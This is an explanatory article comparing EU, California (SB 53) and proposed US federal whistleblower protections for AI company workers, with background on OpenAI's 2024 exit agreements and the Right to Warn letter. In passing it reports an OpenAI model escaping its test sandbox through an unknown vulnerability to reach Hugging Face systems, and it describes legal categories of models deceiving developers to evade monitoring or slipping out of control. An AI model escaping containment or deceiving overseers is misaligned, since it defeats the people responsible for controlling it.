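# AI whistleblower protection compared: the EU AI Office tool, California's SB 53 and the proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act

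## What did AI company insiders say kept them silent in 2024, and which laws followed?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work. Whistleblower law deals mainly with retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm done to a worker for making a report. The subject became prominent in the AI industry in mid-2024, when a group of current and former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind complained publicly that contracts and gaps in the law kept them from warning outsiders about dangers they saw.

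Lawmakers and regulators have since responded in three places. The European Commission opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. A separate directive gives legal protection to people who use the tool. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which is now in force and has sections on whistleblowers at companies that build the most powerful models. In the US Congress, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would apply across the country if it became law.

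Much of the 2024 complaint concerned non-disclosure agreements, which forbid revealing confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising the company. An engineer bound only by a non-disclosure agreement can still tell a newspaper that their former employer is reckless, provided they reveal no secrets. A non-disparagement agreement would forbid that criticism even if it relied entirely on public information.

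### The OpenAI exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that OpenAI's agreement for departing employees forbade them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

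Vested equity is the stake in a company that an employee has already earned by staying long enough. At a private technology company, it often makes up most of a person's pay, and employees tend to see it as similar to salary already in the bank. Employers commonly offer departing employees severance in exchange for silence, and those who would rather talk can decline it. OpenAI's terms instead put at risk equity that departing employees had already earned.

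Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. The opinion article *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the day after Piper's article. In the post, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduced, he said that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so to people who declined to sign. He conceded that earlier exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", which he said should never have been there. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reported that Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and that he had not known about it.

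Piper then published a second article, based on company documents. Some of these documents gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity and carried Altman's signature. Chief executives sign many papers, so the signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his account harder to accept. His other defence, that the company never took anyone's equity, may well be true, but it matters less than it seems to, because a threat like this can keep people quiet as long as they believe it. Since signatories could not mention the agreement, few outsiders could ask whether OpenAI meant the threat.

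OpenAI gave way on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted a message in which the company promised former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units" (its form of equity), whether or not they had signed. This covered people like Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign. OpenAI also confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement terms. The release applied to agreements in which only the employee had promised not to criticise.

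The retreat came six days after Piper's first article. Sayidali and colleagues judged that media coverage forced it and that the law had offered "scant protection". It is uncomfortable that a good outcome depended on somebody willing to risk a fortune by refusing and a journalist able to obtain the documents.

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Altman in 2024 about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disparagement agreements. According to his office, the letter also raised the alleged use of "illegally restrictive" non-disclosure agreements. Grassley later sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

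### The Right to Warn letter

OpenAI's retreat dealt with criticism and equity, but not confidentiality. Twelve days later, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Their main grievance was that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". They could still complain to the companies themselves, but those companies might be the ones neglecting the problem.

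Eleven of the thirteen people who signed the open letter came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two of the seven who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Thirteen self-selected signatories cannot speak for the whole staff of two large companies, and the letter gives no figures on how common their fears were. Still, the OpenAI employees' decision to withhold their names is some evidence that they sincerely feared retaliation.

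The letter's signatories wrote in 2024 that AI companies held a great deal of non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how likely various harms were. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Without effective government oversight, the signatories argued, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but they were bound to silence.

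The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles.

1. A company would neither make nor enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and it would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. The OpenAI dispute plainly lies behind this one.
2. A company would help set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
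3. A company would support a culture of open criticism. Employees could raise concerns about its technology with those same bodies or with the public, so long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. A company would not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The third principle would let employees speak to anyone as long as they kept company secrets. The fourth would let them disclose those secrets as a last resort. The signatories accepted two conditions on such disclosures: people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until a company had created one, the signatories argued, its staff should remain free to go to the public directly.

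With those conditions, the signatories conceded a good deal to the case for confidentiality, which has merit. A company that has spent heavily on a training method has an ordinary commercial interest in keeping it from rivals. Secrecy can also serve safety, because a detailed public account of how a model's safeguards fail also helps anyone who wants to defeat them. And an employer cannot easily tell in advance which employees will judge well and which will publish something harmful over a misunderstanding. The signatories did not dispute that secrets deserve protection, but they objected to the company alone deciding which worries counted as secrets.

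A week before the letter, OpenAI had tried to address criticism in its own way by announcing a Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted that the committee included many of the company's current board members. The announcement followed the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the company's team on controlling future, more capable systems. The committee might give employees somewhere to raise concerns, but it falls well short of the letter's second principle, which calls for anonymity that employees can verify and recipients outside the company.

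A more basic problem was that the letter's four principles were voluntary. A company could adopt them all and abandon them when business was bad, leaving an employee who had relied on them to argue over what the company's promise meant. That is a reason to want legislation, and the signatories also complained about the existing legislation.

### Dangers that break no law

Existing whistleblower law was of little help, the signatories argued in their letter, because it deals mainly with reports of lawbreaking, and no regulation yet covered many of the dangers they had in mind. A law that protects reports of lawbreaking covers an employee only if they can point to a rule they reasonably believed the company was breaking. If an employee tells a government agency that a model is unsafe and no rule covers the danger, the law doesn't protect the report, even if it is accurate, and the employer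 may be free to fire the employee.

The United States has no single whistleblower statute for private companies. Congress has legislated industry by industry, usually after a disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of danger even when no law has been broken, but only if government employees make them. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York an exception.

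During a cybersecurity evaluation, one of OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sayidali and colleagues, who give this example, think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the breach and told a government body beforehand. The danger was concrete and the warning would have been right, but the employee might have struggled to name a statute that the test would violate.

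Legislators had reasons to protect only reports of illegal conduct. Courts routinely decide whether someone broke a law, but well-informed colleagues disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to test or release. An employee who lost that argument inside the company could present it as a safety disclosure. A law that protects warnings about danger therefore needs some threshold of seriousness, and SB 53 and the federal bill set very different ones.

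Supporters of the federal bill have focused on this gap. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote to the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In the letter, which Senator Chuck Grassley's office published in part, they argued that past disclosures by technology workers had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". They cited engineers who revealed that powerful AI models had been released without proper safeguards, and former staff who disclosed data on harm to young people online. These are advocacy groups, but their examples do not depend on a particular view of how dangerous AI is.

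Even with a better definition of a protected report, retaliation would still be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a continuing pattern, but also say that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation. The public facts support only the second claim. Employees who saw the dismissal still had to guess what would happen if they objected too.

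### Where the three schemes stand

The European tool came into operation first, when the AI Office opened it in November 2025. The office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task and be built into many products). The Whistleblower Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, requires member states to protect people from retaliation when they report breaches of listed EU laws, but this protection was not due to cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026. For more than eight months, a person could use the tool without that protection, unless the report also concerned a law already on the directive's list.

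Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the only one of the three measures compared here that is a whistleblower law in force.

The federal bill has made the least progress. Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz. The Senate referred it the same day to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and more than a year later the referral was still the latest action on the bill. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460, according to LegiPlex's tracking page *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1792*. In June 2026, another tracker, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, listed one of the Senate committee's 23 members as a cosponsor.

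With the bill stuck in committee, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy and spending levels for the military. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members like to attach other measures to it. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists the two senators' proposal as Senate amendment 6115 to the defence bill, S. 4784, and notes that it was "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means that it is on file and a senator may call it up later. The same day's list includes well over 200 amendments, nearly all of them to the same bill.

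Disputes unrelated to AI then delayed the defence bill. In mid-July Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war in Iran. On 22 July the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House also arranged to join it to the SAVE America Act, a voter-identification measure for which Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes. The next day the Senate dropped the motion to take up its version, according to BillTrack50. As of mid-October, the Senate version had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Amendment 6115 needs either a Senate floor vote or inclusion in any text that negotiators from the two chambers agree on.

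A third federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, was still a draft in August 2026. It is a broad bipartisan proposal on AI policy that includes whistleblower sections. Sayidali and colleagues welcomed those sections only "to an extent" and called Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 would need new sponsors' signatures, new numbers and new committee referrals in the next Congress. The amendment would lapse with the defence bill it belongs to, or sooner if Congress passes that bill without it. Members can introduce the draft Great American AI Act in any Congress, but they cannot carry over progress made in this one.

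## Who is protected under each scheme?

Protection under the Whistleblower Directive depends on whether a person learned of a breach through work, in almost any capacity. In California it depends on whether the person is an employee and, for some reports, on what their job involves. Under the federal bill it would depend mainly on who pays them. A contractor who tests models could therefore make the same report under all three schemes but be protected under only one.

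### Europe: who may report and who has protection

According to the European Commission, the AI Office's tool is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of a general-purpose AI model, or of an AI system that the office supervises. A provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The supervised systems are mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission lists no conditions on seniority, nationality or place of work. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, so a researcher in San Francisco can also file a report.

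Article 4 of the EU Whistleblower Directive sets out who is protected from retaliation. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Former staff qualify if they learned of the breach during the job, and job applicants if they learned of it during recruitment.

Article 4 also covers some people who report nothing themselves, including "facilitators", who confidentially help someone make a report in a work-related setting, and colleagues or relatives who could face retaliation at work over the report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that California's law has no similar protection for relatives, and that this could strongly discourage reports in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

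The people who may use the tool are therefore not the same as those the directive protects. A researcher's husband who has no professional connection to her employer could not use the tool, but the directive would cover him if her report could lead to retaliation against him in his own job. An engineer in California can use the tool, but the directive will almost certainly not protect them.

The EU Whistleblower Directive tells member states to pass laws and does not itself bind private employers, so a person who suffers retaliation has to rely on a national law, usually in a national court. For employment, that is generally the law of the country where the person habitually works. An employee in the Paris office of an American company can rely on French whistleblower law even if a manager in California ordered the dismissal, and a contract clause choosing American law would not normally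 take that protection away. Under Article 6 of the directive, a report to an EU body counts in the same way as a report to a national authority, so nobody loses protection by going straight to the AI Office.

An American employee of an American company who reports to the European Commission has much less protection. A French or German court would ordinarily have no jurisdiction over a dismissal in San Francisco. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to the Commission. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports about breaches of state, federal and local rules, but not of the AI Act. If the same conduct also breaks an American law, the employee could report it to an American agency and be protected for that report. Otherwise their main defence is to stay anonymous, which the tool allows. The same is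 true for an EU citizen working in San Francisco, because protection depends on where the job is.

### California's two tiers

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which predates SB 53, protects employees in any industry who report a violation of law. SB 53 expanded what employees of AI companies can report under this statute by giving those companies new legal duties. For example, if a large developer publishes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, a member of its sales staff can report that to the state. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, but does not need to work in safety. SB 53's own whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, protects a narrower group of employees and expressly preserves this right for others.

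When a catastrophic risk breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees" who report it. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents are four kinds of event, such as a loss of control of a model that results in injury.

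It is unclear how many employees this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI sets out a broad and a narrow reading. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to loss of property. Anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for addressing that risk, so on the broad reading a substantial share of a company's staff could qualify. On the narrow reading, the definition covers only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to qualify, but that a court may have to decide.

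The broad reading fits the wording better because the definition doesn't require safety to be a person's main duty. But employees have to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled, and the law's notice requirement may help them judge whether they are covered. A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice every year. An engineer who receives the yearly notice has fair evidence that the company regards them as covered, but a poster isn't evidence either way.

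As written, neither tier covers contractors. The institute regards this as a serious limitation because AI companies often use contractors for important work, including safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Outside organisations that evaluate models are also unprotected, even when they take part in a government investigation.

Some people whom companies call contractors may legally be employees. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. There are many exemptions, but a company that builds models would struggle to argue that testing them is outside its business. The institute thinks a full-time contractor on a long contract with one company could argue in court that they are an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation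 Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) also cites the state's expansive definition of "employee" and suggests that developers check whether their contractors' practices comply with the law. This is still a poor substitute for explicit coverage, because the worker would have to win an argument about their employment status before a court considered the retaliation.

The position of former employees is also uncertain. Neither of the two whistleblower sections that SB 53 added to the Labor Code mentions them. Someone fired for reporting a danger can sue, because they were an employee when the company retaliated. The general statute also forbids a new employer from punishing them for a report made in an earlier job. It is unclear whether the law protects a researcher who leaves, reports a danger months later and then faces a threat over their equity or exit agreement. This scenario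 is realistic, since most signatories of the 2024 open letter had already left OpenAI.

### What the late amendments removed

SB 53 covered far more people until the last weeks of drafting. The San Francisco Public Press compared the drafts and found that any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify for protection in early versions. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protection to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors, advisers and board members. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended in June 2025 that the state protect employees, contractors and third parties.

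Legislators may not have noticed the full extent of the change. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's floor vote, listed thirteen recent amendments, including "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections". It did not mention the restriction to safety roles, unless a line about "narrowing and refining various definitions" was meant to cover it. Its summary of the bill still described protection for "an employee", although a statement from the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, used "covered employee" without defining it.

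Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the change. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi defended the compromise, saying that if more people are protected, more of them may use the protection unfairly.

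The Institute for Law & AI criticises the limit but offers another argument for it. People whose job is to assess these risks are probably the best placed to recognise them, so their reports should be better informed. An agency may learn more from fifty reports a year by safety specialists than from five thousand by people who only partly understood what they heard in a meeting.

Critics say SB 53's protections exclude useful witnesses. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) lists contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents as excluded. The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the broadest possible definition is always the most protective, both for whistleblowers and for people affected by the technology.

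The critics have the stronger argument. SB 53 already requires a covered employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, which should exclude most badly informed reports, whoever makes them. A product engineer may also be the only person to see that a company shipped a model before its safety team had finished testing it. The worry about trade secrets is stronger, but SB 53 protects reports only to the authorities and to people inside the company. An employee who gave secrets to a newspaper would have no protection under the section, even if the Legislature had defined "employee" more broadly.

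Under the final version of SB 53, any employee can report a violation of the law itself, but only employees in critical safety roles count as whistleblowers when they report catastrophic risks that break no law. The Public Press overstated this limit when it wrote that the law narrows the definition of whistleblowers to employees in those roles.

### Which companies are frontier developers

SB 53 protects covered employees only at frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have further duties, such as running an anonymous internal reporting process.

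As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That list is now out of date and was probably incomplete at the time. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they use, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, which outsiders may not hear about for months. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was not on the list, although it had written in a letter supporting SB 53, quoted by the California Legislature, that the bill would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

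Anthropic and Google very probably qualify by now, since they compete directly with OpenAI to build the most capable models. Coverage may also change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it begins to implement the law. Employees who are unsure can check whether their company has published a frontier AI framework under SB 53. The law requires one only from large frontier developers, so a company that publishes one has more or less acknowledged that it is covered.

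### The federal bill

The federal bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue. The U.S. Congress text defines an employer as any person or organisation engaged in or affecting commerce that "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. This would cover a small start-up or a hospital that uses AI to read scans, as well as OpenAI. A "covered individual" includes current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job duties.

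Commentators have given conflicting accounts of whether the original bill covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the version offered as an amendment to the defence bill "strengthens it further by extending protection to contractors as well as employees", which implies that the original left them out. Luskin had written in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the original covered independent contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) had said the same in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which was published five weeks before the August article and shares three of its authors.

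Luskin and the July analysis are right that the bill covers independent contractors. Section 2(6)(B) of the bill as introduced names them, including former ones, so the amendment did not add them.

The US bill leaves a gap for people who work for outside evaluation organisations. A laboratory may let such an organisation test a model before release under an unpaid partnership, and the organisation's researchers could discover that the laboratory had reported only its favourable results. Gitau and colleagues point out that these researchers are neither employees nor contractors of the laboratory, so on a plain reading the bill would not protect them against it. They could still have a claim against their own employer if it dismissed them for reporting, but nothing would stop the laboratory from excluding them from future tests. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company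 gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That seems sensible, because protection would then depend on access to the evidence rather than on who employs the witness.

The bill also does not address people who work abroad. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court relied on that presumption when it held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protection did not cover an employee of Boston Scientific's Latin American subsidiaries. An employee in Paris would probably face the same obstacle under the bill.

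### Five people compared

The table applies the three schemes to five people who work or used to work for the same American frontier developer, which also offers its models in the EU. The red-teamer is based in San Francisco, and the company pays them directly. The former researcher also worked in San Francisco and reports after leaving the company. The last column assumes that Congress passes the bill as introduced.

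| Person | EU tool and directive | California | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher in San Francisco | May use the tool. No protection in practice, because the job is in California. | Protected when reporting a violation of law or a catastrophic risk, as a covered employee on either reading. | Protected as an employee. |
| Product engineer in San Francisco | May use the tool. No protection in practice, for the same reason. | Protected when reporting a violation of law. Protected for a lawful catastrophic risk only if their duties include managing such risks. | Protected as an employee, whatever their duties. |
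| Contract red-teamer | May use the tool. The directive covers contractors, but this one works outside the EU. | Not protected, unless a court finds that they are legally an employee. | Protected as an independent contractor. |
| Researcher who left last year | Can probably use the tool, which requires only a professional connection. The directive covers former staff, but this job was in California. | Doubtful, because SB 53 does not mention former employees. | Protected as a former employee. |
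| Employee in Paris | May use the tool. Protected through French law. | Not protected, because California's Labor Code does not govern the job. | Probably not protected, because the bill does not clearly apply abroad. |

The red-teamer's protection depends on where they work and who employs them. If they did the same work from Lyon, French law would protect them. If they stayed in San Francisco but worked for an outside evaluation organisation, they would lose the federal bill's protection against the developer, even if they found the same fault in the same model.

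## Which reports count under each scheme?

Each scheme protects the workers it covers only when they make certain kinds of reports. In the EU, the report must concern a breach of law. California also protects reports about dangers that break no law, but only if those dangers are catastrophic. The federal bill would cover much smaller dangers, as long as the company had failed to deal with them properly.

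### Europe: the danger has to involve a breach

The AI Office's tool accepts reports of what the European Commission calls "harmful practices or other violations" of the AI Act. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous therefore has to connect the danger to something the Act requires or forbids. This is easier for the most capable models, because Article 55 makes much ordinary safety work a legal duty.

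Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. INNOQ's *Article 55* lists four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

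The definition of systemic risk used in Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers risks that arise from a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, for example through foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so an employee who reveals that a company skipped its tests for biological weapons is reporting a breach regardless of the potential death toll. But a company that tested its model thoroughly and took every reasonable precaution may have broken no rule, even if the model is still dangerous. Most disputes will probably be about whether the precautions were good enough, because the duty to "mitigate" is open to interpretation.

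Article 5 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, defines a breach broadly, as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. A company that ran the required tests but designed them to miss the danger could therefore commit a breach even if it technically complied. People may also report reasonable suspicions, attempts at concealment, and future breaches that are "very likely" to occur. A one-in-ten chance would probably not meet that last condition.

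Article 6 protects people only if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the directive's scope. Someone who makes a reasonable mistake about either is still protected. The directive also covers other areas of EU law, including consumer protection, product safety and data protection, so a report that fails as an AI Act complaint may still qualify under one of those.

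### California: catastrophic risks

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covered employees may report that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. The section of the Labor Code that FindLaw reproduces defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

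1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion threshold.

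These conditions leave out some very large harms. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack of any scale falls outside the definition if a human directs the model to carry it out. Hundreds of deaths might not count either if the same model caused them in different ways and at different times, because they would not arise from a single incident.

### California: violations of SB 53

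SB 53 also lists four critical safety incidents. An employee's right to report does not depend directly on this list. It helps to determine who is a covered employee, and it tells companies which events they must report to the state:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
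3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception.

The first item on the list includes property damage in the version that defines covered employees, but not in the version that binds companies. A company therefore doesn't have to report a theft of model weights that causes only financial loss.

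Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An employee with reasonable cause to believe the company missed a deadline can report that as a violation of SB 53. But three of the four types of critical safety incident require actual harm, so a developer usually has no duty to report a near miss and doesn't violate the law by not reporting it.

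Employees can also report other violations of SB 53. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Large frontier developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an accusation of this kind by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. An employee who knew of such a failure could report it without estimating how many people might die.

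The weakness of this route is that companies write their own frameworks. A company may drop a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and employees can then no longer hold it to that commitment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points.

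### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 sets two standards of belief. Large frontier developers must let covered employees use an anonymous internal channel if the employees believe "in good faith", which requires only honesty, that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. To be protected from retaliation, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that there is such a danger or violation, which means that a reasonable person with the same information could reach the same conclusion.

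Under SB 53, a covered employee who honestly suspects a colleague of tampering with a safety test, but has no real evidence, may use the internal channel. If the company then identifies and demotes them, the Institute for Law & AI thinks they would have no claim under the law's retaliation section. There is a case for having two standards, since a company should want to hear about hunches, while a court should want firmer evidence before holding an employer liable. But an employee could easily assume that using the official channel protects them from retaliation. It would be wise for an employee in this position to write down any evidence for their suspicion before reporting it.

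### The federal bill: dangers and the company's response

The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers two kinds of problem, one of which is an "AI security vulnerability". This is any security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, meaning technology roughly as capable as the best systems of the time, by theft or other means. A report doesn't require that anyone has stolen anything or been hurt, so an engineer who found a leading model's weights on a poorly protected server could report it at once.

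The proposed US Act defines an "AI violation" as either an AI-related breach of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It would protect a person who reasonably believes the conduct they report fits either definition, even if they turn out to be wrong.

Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger. The bill's text is slightly narrower, because the report has to concern a failure to respond to the danger. If an engineer reported a flaw to a federal agency within hours of discovering it, the company could argue that it had not yet had a chance to respond. A court might reject that argument, since the bill does not require anyone to report internally first. An employee would still have a stronger case if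 they could show that managers knew of the danger and did too little.

The bill doesn't define "substantial" or "specific", but courts have interpreted the same words in the law for federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In a second decision in 2010, the court held that a former chief of the US Park Police had made a protected disclosure when she told a newspaper that accidents had increased on a parkway because it had too few patrols. The test can therefore cover harms far smaller than 50 deaths in a single incident. But a harm that might come only in the distant future counts as less specific, so a warning about a model that a company plans to build in three years could fail the test.

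### Do high thresholds deter reports?

The Institute for Law & AI expects California's threshold to discourage whistleblowers, because the risks of AI are new and their potential harm is extremely hard to estimate. It calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths unprecedented and notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. Nobody has yet measured the effect. Starting in January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees, but nobody will be able to tell from it how many people stayed silent.

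The best argument for a numerical threshold is certainty. An employee, a company and a judge can all understand "more than 50 people", but they may disagree about what is "substantial". The threshold is easy to apply to events that have already happened, because officials can count the victims, but hard to apply to warnings. An employee who fears a future attack has to guess the number of victims and then decide whether the risk is "foreseeable and material", a test with no number.

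The Legislature's reasons for focusing SB 53 on severe risks mostly concern the duties of companies. It said in the law's findings that it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A California Assembly committee analysis described incident reporting as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". These are sensible reasons to spare companies paperwork and keep trivial incidents away from a small state office, but they are weaker reasons to limit what a worried employee may tell the Attorney General, who can set a weak report aside. The Legislature used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk for company duties and whistleblower protections, and it didn't explain in its findings why the threshold for whistleblowers needed to be so high.

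Industry support for the law as it stands has also weakened. OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request is weak evidence of OpenAI's view on the reporting threshold, because a company can want stricter safety rules without wanting more whistleblowers.

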